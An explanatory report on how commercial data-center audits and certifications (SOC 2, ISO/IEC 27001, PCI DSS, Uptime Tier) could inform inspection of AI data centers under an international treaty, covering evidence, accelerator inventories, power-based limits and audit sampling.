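# Commercial data-center audits and certifications as precedent for AI treaty inspection

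## Four commercial audits and the inspections an AI treaty would need

In a data-center audit, someone from outside the company examines a computing facility, or the company that runs it, against a written standard. Banks, shops and hospitals keep records on machines that other companies own, in buildings their own staff never enter. They cannot check the locks, the backup generators or the list of people with administrator passwords, so they rely on an accountant, a certifier or an engineer who can. The four schemes relevant here are SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, PCI DSS and the Uptime Institute's Tier Certification. In all four, the outsider does not need to read customers' data to report on a facility.

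Governments that agreed to limit the development of AI would have a similar problem. Each would want to know what the other's data centers were doing without letting a rival read its own models or code. As of December 2026, no treaty in force opens AI data centers to foreign inspectors, so people have to study how commercial audits work and where they have failed, along with a fairly small body of proposals for what treaty inspectors would do.

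### The four schemes

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body of US accountants. Independent licensed accountants examine a system that a company uses to serve its customers, such as a cloud storage service, and the controls around it. Controls are the rules, processes and devices that should prevent or reveal a problem, such as badge readers or quarterly reviews of who still has a password. The accountants judge these controls against criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, currently set out in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)*. The examination ends in a long report with a signed opinion, which is not public. According to the AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*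 (2022), the report is for the company itself and outsiders who know the system well enough to understand it, such as customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators. No rule sets how often a company must be examined, though customers generally expect a new report about once a year.

The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on proposed SOC 2 criteria that would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The draft adds points on AI governance, the management of training data, and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. The AICPA is also consulting on the separate criteria for how a company describes its own system (O'Bannon, November 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

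ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and its current edition dates from 2022. It covers an organization's information security management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and reviews the organization uses to protect its information. Auditors spend less time checking individual controls, such as the lock on a particular door, than checking whether the organization has identified its important risks, put controls in place and reviewed them. A certification body, usually a private company, does the audit and issues a certificate that lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year in between. The client can show the one- or two-page certificate to anyone, but the detailed findings normally stay with the client.

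The PCI Security Standards Council, which the big card brands founded, writes the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) to protect card numbers. The standard has twelve principal requirements, from network security to written policies; the ninth covers physical access. The Council leaves it to others, such as the card brands and the banks that handle merchants' card payments, to decide who must prove compliance. According to *PCI DSS v4.0 Overview*, a guide from the security vendor Tenable, businesses with more than six million card transactions a year are in the top level and need an annual report from an assessor. The assessor can be a Qualified Security Assessor from an outside firm or an Internal Security Assessor employed by the business. Smaller businesses can often complete a self-assessment questionnaire instead. The main documents are a Report on Compliance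 and a shorter Attestation of Compliance, which go to the bank or card brand that required them.

The current version, 4.0.1, dates from June 2024. It corrected and clarified version 4.0 without adding or deleting requirements, and PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published* (2024) stated that it would be the only active version after 31 December 2024. The standard may change before long, as the PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) invited the industry to advise, between June and July 2026, on whether it needs revising, including for the effects of AI.

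Tier Certification instead assesses whether the building will keep running. The Uptime Institute, a private company, wrote the standard and grants the awards itself. The Tiers range from I, for a site with basic power and cooling, to IV, for a site that should keep running through any single equipment failure. According to the Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification*, the aim is to verify that a facility's design, construction and operation meet the specifications for its Tier, and the company gives a separate award for each. The design award is based on documents alone and lapses after two years, and the Uptime Institute requires it before an operator can apply for the award for the finished building. For that second award, engineers visit and watch demonstration tests. It has no expiry date, but under the Uptime Institute's *Award Terms and Conditions* it holds only until the operator modifies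 the facility, for instance by changing the equipment that supplies power or the paths that distribute it. The operations award covers staffing, maintenance and procedures, and the Uptime Institute grants it for three years at Gold, two at Silver and one at Bronze.

Tier Certification has little to do with secrets or data, but it covers power and cooling, which limit how many accelerators (the chips, such as GPUs, that train and run AI models) a hall can run. An engineer who has traced every electrical feed knows roughly how much computing the building could support. The Uptime Institute's sales material claims that its engineers check every system, down to individual valves and feeds, while other schemes rely on samples. The claim is plausible because a building's power and cooling equipment has far fewer parts to check than a year of access logs has entries.

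| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | PCI DSS | Tier Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 2017 criteria, points of focus revised 2022 | 2022 edition | 4.0.1 (June 2024) | Uptime's Tier Standards |
| Author | AICPA | ISO and IEC | PCI Security Standards Council | Uptime Institute |
| Examiner | Licensed accounting firm | Certification body | Outside or internal assessor; self-assessment for many smaller firms | Uptime Institute |
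| Subject | Controls around a service | Management of information security | Protection of card data | Power, cooling, operations |
| Frequency | No fixed interval; usually yearly | Three-year certificate, yearly surveillance | Yearly for the largest merchants | On award; expiry differs by award |
| Document | Report with signed opinion | Certificate | Report on Compliance, Attestation of Compliance | Award for a named facility |
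| Readers | Customers and other informed parties | Anyone the client shows it to | Banks and card brands | Owners, investors, customers |

### Opinions, certificates and who vouches for the examiner

People in the industry loosely call all of these "certifications", but they differ in a way that matters for a treaty. SOC 2 is an attestation, which is an accountant's signed opinion on claims made by the company's management. ISO/IEC 27001 and Tier are certifications, in which an outside body declares that a standard is met. Accreditation is the formal approval of the certification body itself by a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain. ISO (2024), introducing a separate standard for the firms that certify against 27001, gives the reason: "to trust the certificate, one must trust the certifier".

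PCI DSS fits neither pattern neatly. The PCI Security Standards Council qualifies the assessors, and the Attestation of Compliance is a declaration form that, despite its name, contains no accountant's opinion. Uptime both writes its standard and certifies data centers against it.

An attestation has one clear advantage over a certificate for a reader who distrusts the host (the state, or the operator on its territory, whose facility is under inspection). A certificate shows only that the host passed the audit, while an attestation such as a SOC 2 report can also show the accountant's tests and their results, in detail that depends on the report's type.

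In a Type 1 report, the accountant considers whether the controls, as management describes them, are suitably designed as of a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period, often three months to a year, and the accountant also tests whether the controls worked throughout it. According to the AICPA, a Type 2 report contains a description of the system, management's written assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls were well designed and worked, and the accountant's opinion on those claims, with the tests and their results.

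Suppose an operator states that only people with a valid badge can enter the machine hall. For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the badge readers and the procedure for cancelling badges would keep others out if staff followed the rules. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might pick some of the employees who left during the year and check when each badge stopped working. A state can behave well on the day of a visit, so something like Type 2 would be far more useful for a treaty. However, a Type 2 report still covers only a past period, and it relies on records that the operator made and kept.

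AI companies already undergo these audits. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, which rent out accelerators on a very large scale, give customers SOC 2 Type 2 reports and hold ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for their cloud services, and their payment-related services undergo PCI DSS assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic offer SOC 2 Type 2 reports to business customers. People who run these data centers would therefore not be surprised if an auditor requested access logs. But the reports cover the services that customers buy, so a cluster that only trains the company's next model may fall outside them, and security standards also have gaps at such training sites. Accountants are also moving into AI products. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have launched a certification for the business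 risk of AI systems and agents, which is a different subject from what a data center's accelerators are being used for.

### What states might want to check

The simplest thing to check is how many accelerators a country has and where they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, made this the starting point for nearly everything else. They recommend tracking chips through a fairly narrow supply chain rather than searching for secret data centers, partly because covert sites may be hard to find and partly because developers are getting better at splitting one training run across many sites.

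A harder task is to show that none of the known accelerators is taking part in a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart propose that the operator keep a register of what its chips did and the inspectors confirm as many entries as they can. The operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose, for illustration, that a hall runs 10,000 accelerators for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors confirm 6.9 million of them, the remaining 300,000 are too few for a banned run that needs 2 million. But ten such halls would leave 3 million unconfirmed, which is enough if the developer can split the run across them. This is why Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centers.

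An agreement might also require some facilities to stand idle, for instance during a pause in development. An idle hall draws little power and gives off little heat, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that operators already meter power for the whole facility. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, but this hardly matters when almost no computing is permitted. However, an empty hall also draws little power, so inspectors would still have to go in and count the chips to check that they had not been moved elsewhere.

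States might also want to test each other's models for emerging dangerous abilities. Commercial data-center audits offer little help with this, and the testing itself is immature. According to the *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, AI capabilities still outpace evaluators' ability to test them.

### What the published proposals assume inspectors could see

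Scher and Thiergart give inspectors the modest job of visiting data centers, counting the chips and setting up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. States could start on this immediately, whereas most of the other methods in their study need years of research. But the host has to let foreign inspectors into the building, and the inspectors need a trustworthy list of what they should find there.

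The existing practice closest to AI treaty inspection is the enforcement of US export controls on AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes inspectors who compare the chips and serial numbers at a facility with those reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge of the controls. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the paper, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. The paper recommends checking the credentials of company representatives against names submitted in advance, testing that the equipment works, and looking for tampering on labels and serial-number stickers. One indictment is little evidence of how common such deception is, but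 if a few people at a commercial firm could stage an inspection, a government could presumably stage a more convincing one.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would require more than a count. It treats power draw, heat and network traffic measured from outside the building only as clues. For reasonable assurance, it would combine tamper-proof cameras, safeguards on the chips themselves and on-site inspectors. It compares this approach with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps more than 23,000 seals on nuclear facilities and increasingly monitors them around the clock.

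In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rely less on visitors and more on instruments and informants. They propose six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The methods that rely on people need the least preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many staff are complicit and how well they lie. A host could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

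*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates agreements that regulate computing in data centers as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. It assumes special-purpose verification hardware in the host's data centers and a separate data center that both sides have checked and trust. Ansari is more pessimistic about the order of events, because the hardware a treaty needs most is also the least mature. Classifiers that use signals such as power and network traffic have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud environments, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work.

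All of these schemes risk exposing the host's secrets. Arms control already has a compromise, called managed access, in which agreed limits protect them but the inspector still gets an answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains the best-known version. During a challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another of cheating, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or have inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern some other way. In an accelerator hall, the host might turn off screens and cover cabling but let inspectors choose which cabinets the staff open.

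Some AI treaty proposals also include challenge inspections. *Article X* of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have the new agency collect reports that states gather by their own means, and would require it to protect any commercial, industrial and state secrets it learns. It is still an open question who would send the inspectors. *Who Watches?*, from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in past arms control agreements. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements among many states, they did so in 53% of cases, and a body created by the treaty or an existing outside body handled the rest. The Centre favors a three-layer hybrid for a future AI treaty.

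### The cooperative client

Commercial audits are designed for a client who mostly cooperates. A SOC 2 examination starts from management's own description of the system. The client hires the auditor, hands over the records and makes staff available because it wants the report. Auditors know that clients sometimes lie, and their professional rules require skepticism, but they don't plan an ordinary SOC 2 engagement around a client that controls the local police and the telephone network and may have built a second hall that appears in no record. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to defeat verification come from well-resourced states, and Baker and colleagues want methods that work even against a state determined to hide what it is doing.

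For each part of a commercial audit, from how auditors gather evidence to how they report it, the question is whether it would still work if the host were a state with a reason to deceive and the reader were a rival state. A deceptive host could make the report false, and a rival state could use the visit to spy on the host or refuse to believe an honest result. Trust in an audit is a matter of degree, and researchers have proposed AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an audit of an AI company can support.

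Some host states would be complying with the treaty. Like an honest cloud company, such a state wants an easy way to prove its compliance without revealing anything else. Commercial audit practices might work for it with few changes, but inspectors will not know when they arrive whether the host is complying.

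## Gathering evidence inside the facility

An auditor inside a data center can gather evidence in four ways: by asking staff, watching someone do a task, examining records and equipment, or repeating a control to see whether the result is the same. Suppose the operator requires staff to cancel a departing employee's badge within one working day. The auditor could ask the security manager whether this happens, watch a clerk cancel a badge, or check the records to see when a particular former employee's badge stopped working. The auditor could also repeat the quarterly check that the operator's own staff are supposed to do, comparing the list of everyone who left during the year with the list of working badges.

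### How auditors rank their evidence

*AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, ranks these methods by the strength of the evidence they usually produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, examining documents and repeating the control. The standard applies to audits of controls over financial reporting, but accountants who do SOC 2 work use the same four methods in broadly the same order.

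Auditors cannot establish that a control worked just by asking people about it. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an association of US audit firms, makes this point about financial controls, and the AICPA's attestation standards, which govern SOC 2, have the same rule. An accountant testing a control must combine questions with other procedures that show how staff applied it, how consistently, and who did so. Managers who give wrong answers are usually honest, but they tend to describe the procedure as written and may not know that the night shift has stopped following it.

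According to the Center for Audit Quality, checking that someone signed off on a review gives "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. If a manager signs the quarterly badge review, the auditor still needs to see which badges the manager questioned and what happened to them.

PCI DSS, the payment-card security standard, uses three terms for how assessors gather evidence. "Examine" means evaluating evidence such as documents, screenshots, configuration files and logs. "Observe" means watching an action or looking at something in the environment, such as a lock. "Interview" means talking to staff, for instance to confirm that they know a procedure. Each requirement comes with testing procedures that begin with one or more of these verbs, so two assessors from different firms should do roughly the same work. A treaty's inspection manual could copy this format quite easily.

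Auditors who certify against ISO/IEC 27001 rank observation first. deGRANDSON's *Evidence for ISO 27001:2022 Annex A compliance*, a training firm's guide that draws on an earlier edition of the rules for certification bodies, calls it the best quality of evidence. The two rankings conflict less than they seem to, because "observation" means different things in each. An accountant usually observes an employee performing a task, and employees are careful when an auditor is standing next to them. The examples in deGRANDSON's guide are mostly about the state of things, such as whether a door is locked or whether the asset register contains the assets the auditor has seen. Employees can't change these facts just by being careful in front of the auditor. This second kind of observation is much more useful for a treaty, since the host's staff will be on their best behavior during an inspection.

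### Which controls need a look in person

Certification bodies also have guidance on which method suits which control, in Annex E of ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, which sets requirements for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 27001. CQI's *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* (2024), written by a co-editor of 27006-1, explains that a table in the annex indicates where an auditor might use system testing or visual inspection. The table also lists possible evidence that the company designed each control properly and put it into practice. ISO labels the annex "informative", which means that auditors may depart from it.

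System testing means looking at the system itself, for example by reading its settings at the console or running a testing tool. Visual inspection means going to the place. In an older version of the table, a mark for visual inspection meant that reading documents or interviewing people was not sufficient. The marks covered entry doors, loading areas, power supplies, cabling, and the disposal or reuse of equipment. System testing was usually necessary to check that former staff had lost their access rights.

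However, that older table did not mark visual inspection for two controls that would be very important under a treaty, the inventory of assets and the removal of property from the site. For the inventory, its only guidance was that the auditor should identify the assets. This is reasonable when the purpose is to protect information, since a missing server matters mainly for the data on it, but under an AI treaty the missing server would itself be the violation. The 2024 table follows the newer list of 93 controls and may mark them differently, but the purpose of the audit has not changed.

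Auditors have also been doing more of their work remotely. *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024), a mandatory document from the International Accreditation Forum, an association of accreditation bodies, gave certification bodies until 31 March 2026 to use the new edition of the standard for all clients. Under the old edition, a certification body needed its accreditation body's approval if remote work made up more than 30% of the planned on-site time. The new edition dropped that requirement, but the audit report must now state how far the auditors used remote methods and how well those methods worked. A video tour is adequate when the client is honest, but it would be close to useless for treaty inspection because the host would control the camera and could film a different building.

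### A year of badge entries

Auditors can use much the same evidence in SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits to test an operator's claim that only authorized staff entered a data hall throughout a year. Both standards cover physical access control, which a mapping by Open Security Architecture places under criterion CC6.4 in SOC 2 and under controls 7.1 to 7.4 and 7.6 in ISO/IEC 27001.

The auditor starts by asking how the system is meant to work, including who approves access, which doors have readers, and what happens when someone forgets a badge. URM Consulting's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A Physical Controls* advises companies to have a staff member ready to demonstrate the entry system and its reports. The auditor uses the answers to decide what to test, but they are not yet evidence that the system worked.

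The auditor then needs lists from the badge system of everyone with access to the hall and every entry during the year. If the operator emailed these, the auditor would not know whether someone had deleted rows on the way. So the auditor watches an employee run the query and notes the settings on the screen, including the dates, doors and any filters. The auditor also writes down the number of rows and checks that the file received has the same number. A filter that leaves out contractors, for example, could remove the entries that matter, though it would probably be there by accident.

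Watching the extraction shows that the file matches the system. Whether the system holds every entry is a separate matter, and there are several ways to check:

- The auditor walks through the door with a visitor's badge at a known time and looks for that entry in the log.
- The auditor compares the doors on the floor plan with the doors in the system. A door without a reader leaves no entries at all.
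- Other records can point to entries that ought to be there. If a maintenance ticket shows that a technician replaced a cooling pump in the hall on 14 March, the log should show the technician coming in.
- Gaps in the numbering of entries, or a day on which nobody entered a busy hall, need an explanation.

Next, the auditor selects a sample of entries from the log and traces each one to an approval, which should predate the entry and come from someone with the authority to give it. Starting from the log can reveal a person who entered without approval, provided the log is complete. The auditor would miss that person by starting from the approvals and looking for matching entries.

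Finally, the auditor walks through the facility to look for ways to enter that the badge log would not record, such as a propped-open door, a loading dock that leads straight into the hall, or staff holding doors for each other. Even a clean result supports a narrower claim than the operator's. It shows only that the badges that opened the doors belonged, as far as the auditor tested, to approved people, and someone could still have borrowed a badge. Commercial customers generally accept this uncertainty, and cameras at the doors help to reduce it.

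### The same method for accelerators

To check a treaty claim that no accelerator left the hall during the year except as the host declared, inspectors would use the asset register in place of the badge list. The register is the operator's list of its equipment, usually with a serial number and location for each item. Delivery notes, repair tickets and disposal certificates would take the place of the approvals.

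The inspectors can begin with arithmetic. Say the register showed 9,600 accelerators at the start of the year. During the year the operator took delivery of 800 more, sent 310 faulty ones back to the manufacturer, received 290 replacements and had 40 destroyed. The hall should now contain

9,600 + 800 − 310 + 290 − 40 = 10,340 accelerators.

If the inspectors count 10,325 accelerators, a discrepancy of fifteen needs an explanation. Fifteen accelerators pose no threat, and the most likely explanation is poor paperwork. It would be more worrying if the totals matched only because the host had invented 2,000 repairs. Accelerators break fairly often in large clusters, so a return to the manufacturer is the most natural cover for moving them elsewhere.

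The IAEA does a similar calculation for nuclear material. A facility submits a physical inventory listing, which itemizes its nuclear material by type, quantity, location and form, with any changes since the last report. The IAEA then compares the state's figures with its own inspectors' measurements (Krawec, 2026). In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec proposes a similar hardware inventory report for data centers, which operators would submit in confidence to a central authority. It would cover chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no authority can require it.

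Accelerators are easier to account for than uranium because they can be counted individually and each has its own serial number, while a plant that handles uranium as powder or liquid always has some measurement error. But inspectors can confirm that a material is uranium with a radiation detector, and they can't authenticate an accelerator from the serial number on its sticker alone, because stickers can be forged.

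As with the badges, the direction of the check matters, but here inspectors need to check both ways. They can find missing accelerators by picking entries in the register and looking for the machines, and undeclared ones by picking machines in the hall and looking for them in the register. The commercial check that an asset register "contains assets observed" goes only from the hall to the register. PCI DSS has a closer precedent for serial numbers, though for a much smaller object. Shops have to list the make, model, location and serial number of their card readers and inspect them for tampering or substitution, because thieves swap them for doctored copies. The assessor compares the actual devices with the list.

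Many accelerators also report a serial number electronically, so inspectors could compare it with the one on the label. This only helps if the reading does not pass through the host's management software, which could return any number the host liked. The inspectors might need to start a few servers of their choosing from their own drive, or connect their own reader. The host would then worry about sabotage or spying. To address this, inspectors could bring several identical readers and let the host pick some to take apart before the others are used. The host could also clear its models and data from the chosen servers beforehand.

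Two counts a year apart would not detect an accelerator that left the day after the first, ran in another building for eleven months and returned before the second. A badge log is at least supposed to cover every day in between. For accelerators, the equivalent is a camera at each exit or a seal on each cabinet, so the cameras in Scher and Thiergart's proposal matter as much as the counting. They also note that none of this works without a secure supply chain, because inspectors have to locate the chips before they can track them.

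### Switching the power off

The Uptime Institute's engineers, by contrast, test the building itself. They begin with the design drawings for the electrical system, cooling pipes, generators and controls. They look for any single component or path whose loss would cut off power or cooling to the machines, and the operator has to correct the design before the institute awards certification.

The site visit follows once the building is finished, ideally before customers move their computers in. The engineers compare the installation with the drawings, and then the operator must show that it works. Since the hall is often still empty, the operator fills it with load banks, large electric heaters that draw as much power and give off as much heat as the planned computers would.

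For a Tier III award, the operator's staff shut down pieces of equipment one after another, as they would for maintenance, such as a generator, a chiller, a battery system, a section of pipe or a switchboard. The heaters have to stay on and the room has to stay within its temperature limits. For Tier IV, the operator also simulates failures, and the building has to cope without anyone stepping in. The operator fails if the hall loses power, regardless of what the drawings show.

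This is the hardest of the commercial tests to fake because, although the host's staff do all the switching while outsiders watch, the result doesn't depend on the host's records. Treaty inspectors could adapt it to look for undeclared halls. They could ask the host to shut down every declared hall for an hour, then measure the electricity still flowing into the site. The remaining load should roughly match the lights, the offices and some cooling. If it is several megawatts higher, another hall may be running on the same supply. The cost would limit how often inspectors could do this. With 8,000 accelerators that would otherwise rent for, say, $2 an hour each, the host loses $16,000 an hour, plus the time it takes to restart the work.

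The IAEA's procedure for verifying a facility's design resembles the Uptime Institute's two stages. A state gives the IAEA design information about a nuclear facility, and inspectors then visit to verify that the building matches. They can return during construction, operation and closure. At some plants they have used laser scanners to map a room in three dimensions and see what has changed since the last visit. Uptime, by contrast, bases its award for a constructed facility on one round of tests and makes the operator responsible for reporting later modifications.

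The bigger difference is what the visitors look for. Uptime's engineers check that everything on the drawings exists and works. They have little reason to search for an extra power feed that is not on the drawings, because it does no harm to a Tier rating. An IAEA inspector wants to know whether the facility could do something the state has not declared, and so looks for things like unexplained pipes. A treaty that used Tier-style engineers would also have to ask them to look for undeclared capabilities, which would probably require new instructions more than new skills.

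Design checks also depend on the state reporting the building in time. In 2007 Iran announced that it would go back to an older rule, under which states only had to give the IAEA design information 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA did not accept that Iran could do this unilaterally. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about Fordow, an enrichment plant that was already under construction. A data center goes up faster than an enrichment plant and looks much like a warehouse, so an AI treaty would probably need to require notice when the host decides to build.

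### How power limits the number of accelerators

The load-bank test also establishes how many kilowatts the building can deliver to computers and remove as heat, which limits how many accelerators can run there at once. NVIDIA, the main maker of accelerators, lists a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts for its DGX H100 server, which contains eight H100 accelerators. A hall that can support 10 megawatts of computers can therefore run at most 980 of these servers at full power (10,000 ÷ 10.2), or 7,840 accelerators. The real number would be somewhat lower, since storage and network switches also need electricity.

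A declaration of 7,000 H100s is believable, but if the host declares 3,000, inspectors should ask what the other six megawatts are for. The host may have a good explanation, since companies often build ahead of demand.

The cap is only as good as the inspectors' knowledge of which chips are inside. The same calculation for an older and a newer NVIDIA server, again with the maker's maximum figures, gives quite different results for the same 10 megawatts:

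| Server (eight accelerators each) | Maximum draw | Most accelerators in a 10 MW hall | Their combined peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX A100 | 6.5 kW | 12,304 | 3.8 exaflops |
| DGX H100 | 10.2 kW | 7,840 | 7.8 exaflops |
| DGX B200 | 14.3 kW | 5,592 | 12.6 exaflops |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, here in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. A hall full of old A100s holds more than twice as many accelerators as a hall full of B200s but has less than a third of the computing speed. If a hall mixes chips, inspectors can learn fairly little from the power figure alone. A hall that splits its power evenly between A100s and B200s can hold up to 8,944 accelerators, which exceeds the H100 cap even if the host uses no tricks. If the treaty limits computing capacity rather than the number of chips, inspectors would have to assume the host has the most efficient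 chip it could have obtained, which would make the cap rather generous.

Operators can also set accelerators to draw less than their maximum power. This usually reduces speed proportionally less than power, so a host could fit more chips under the same power limit. Chips that are switched off draw no power, so a storeroom of spare accelerators would not show up in power measurements.

The redundancy behind a Tier award creates a loophole. A highly rated building often has two complete power systems, each able to carry the whole load alone, and its award depends on keeping one in reserve. A host that no longer cared about reliability could use both and, if the cooling kept up, run up to twice the commissioned load, or about 15,700 H100s in the example. Inspectors who want a safe upper limit should therefore add up the capacity of the installed equipment, including the backups, instead of using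 the figure on the certificate.

### When the host keeps the records

All the audits above rely on records that the operator produces. In the badge example, the operator supplies the log, the approvals, the list of former staff and the maintenance tickets. Auditors compare these records because a cheating employee would find it hard to alter all of them without leaving a mismatch, since each has its own keeper and most keepers have no reason to lie.

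A state can instruct everyone at once, or give a team a year to write consistent records for a building that works quite differently. Watching an employee run the query would then prove only that the screen shows what the state's programmers wanted. The auditor's own test entry would appear correctly because the badge system works, but the entries from last March would still be invented. When the same author has written all the records, agreement between them is very weak evidence that they are true. It might even count slightly against the host, because real paperwork usually has some errors.

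The IAEA checks information from different sources against each other. Krawec describes three streams: what the state provides, what the IAEA collects through its own inspections and other activities, and everything else, including open sources and what other states volunteer. She argues that an AI regime should have the same overlap between sources. She considers an open-source database the most practical first step because no government has to consent to it. Researchers could fill it with shipping information on computing hardware, company announcements and research papers. The database would not prove what is inside a data hall, but if public shipping records show 12,000 accelerators arriving at a site declared to have 8,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 4,000.

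Inside the facility, the question for each piece of evidence is whether the inspector can get it without going through the host's systems.

| Evidence | How a deceptive host could spoil it | What an inspector could collect instead |
|---|---|---|
| Badge log | Invent or delete past entries | Recordings from the inspectorate's own cameras at the doors |
| Asset register | Leave machines out | A count by hand, checked in both directions |
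| Repair and disposal records | Invent breakdowns | The manufacturer's own records, if it is abroad; the broken parts themselves |
| Serial numbers | Copy labels; alter the software that reports them | A reading with the inspectors' own device |
| Power readings | Adjust the meter | A meter that both sides have examined, on the incoming cable |
| Staff answers | Coach the staff | Separate interviews without the host's officials in the room |

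The evidence inspectors collect themselves is mostly about the present. They can count the hardware in the hall and measure its power draw, but information about the past has to come from the host, a third party, or a device they left behind on an earlier visit. This is the main weakness of using a commercial-style audit to inspect a state, and it explains why the technical proposals put so much effort into equipment that stays in place.

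The power sensors and network taps that Baker and colleagues propose are devices of this kind, and so are server enclosures that reveal tampering. Both sides would have to examine and trust the devices. Operators could fit the sensors and taps around existing chips, and secured computers would then confidentially check the readings against what the host declared. None of this is ready to install. The sensors and enclosures still need design work, or at least a search for suitable existing products, and the analysis has unsolved problems. The scheme uses satellite images and open sources only as a supplement because they are easier to fool.

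The accelerators might also be used to check their own location. In Scher and Thiergart's version, a chip exchanges signed messages with servers around the world, and the servers time its replies. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds, round trip, can be no more than about 200 kilometers from the server. This is precise enough to show that the chip has not gone abroad, but not that it is still in the hall. The signature depends on a secret key inside the chip. If the host extracts the key, any computer near the server can answer in the chip's place while the chip is somewhere else.

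The remaining method is asking people questions, which auditors rank lowest. Writers on AI treaties are more hopeful about it than accountants are, but also more divided. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective for a wide range of claims, while Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. Both have in mind something different from an auditor's interview with a security manager, in which one person speaks for the company and the auditor treats the answer as a lead. Inspectors could ask twenty technicians separately what they did on an ordinary Tuesday and look for inconsistencies. Accountants are right that one manager's word is weak evidence, but that doesn't mean interviews are weak against a state that needs hundreds of people to tell the same story.

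## Sampling records, machines and sites

Auditors rarely test everything. If 150 people each pass through the doors of a data hall ten times a day, the badge log grows by about 550,000 entries a year. At three minutes per entry, one auditor would need about 15 working years to trace them all to their approvals. So the auditor traces a few dozen entries and uses them to judge how often the control fails.

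The sample size depends on the confidence the auditor wants, the highest failure rate they would tolerate, and the number of failures they expect to find. HUD (2011), the US housing department, asks auditors for at least 90% confidence, treats a failure rate of 5% to 10% as tolerable, and expects no failures in the sample. At 90% confidence, this gives 48 items for a 5% rate and 23 for 10%. Linford & Co, an accounting firm that does SOC 2 examinations, also aims for at least 90% confidence when the population (the full set of items) numbers 250 or more. It has a separate table for smaller populations and for controls that operate less often. A quarterly access review happens four times a year, so the auditor can reasonably look at most of them.

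### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a control fails at a rate p. A randomly chosen item is then clean with probability 1 − p, and if the population is much larger than the sample, all n items are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor decides how much risk of a misleadingly clean sample to accept and calls this β, which is 10% for 90% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to β and solving for p gives

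p = 1 − β^(1/n).

If the true failure rate were higher than p, the chance of drawing a sample with no failures would be less than β. The auditor can therefore say, with confidence 1 − β, that the true rate is at most p.

A sample of 25 items is fairly common. If all 25 are clean, the auditor can rule out only failure rates above about 8.8% at 90% confidence. Sixty clean items rule out rates above about 4.9% at 95% confidence. These are rather weak results, since a control that fails one time in twelve would still pass the 25-item test about 11% of the time.

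The AICPA publishes tables of the upper limits on failure rates that auditors can infer from a sample. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces one of them, gives an upper limit of 1.5% at 95% confidence for a sample of 200 items with no failures. One failure raises the limit to 2.4%, and two raise it to 3.2%. An auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate would accept any of these results.

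The formula assumes a random draw. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, also covers nonstatistical samples, which rely on the auditor's judgment. An auditor who picks entries this way may do a good job but can't attach an exact confidence level to the result. The standard also notes that sampling calculations address only whether errors appear in the sample in proportion to their frequency in the records, not how the auditor treats them. If the auditor accepts a forged approval as genuine, the error goes uncounted.

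### Finding a few missing accelerators

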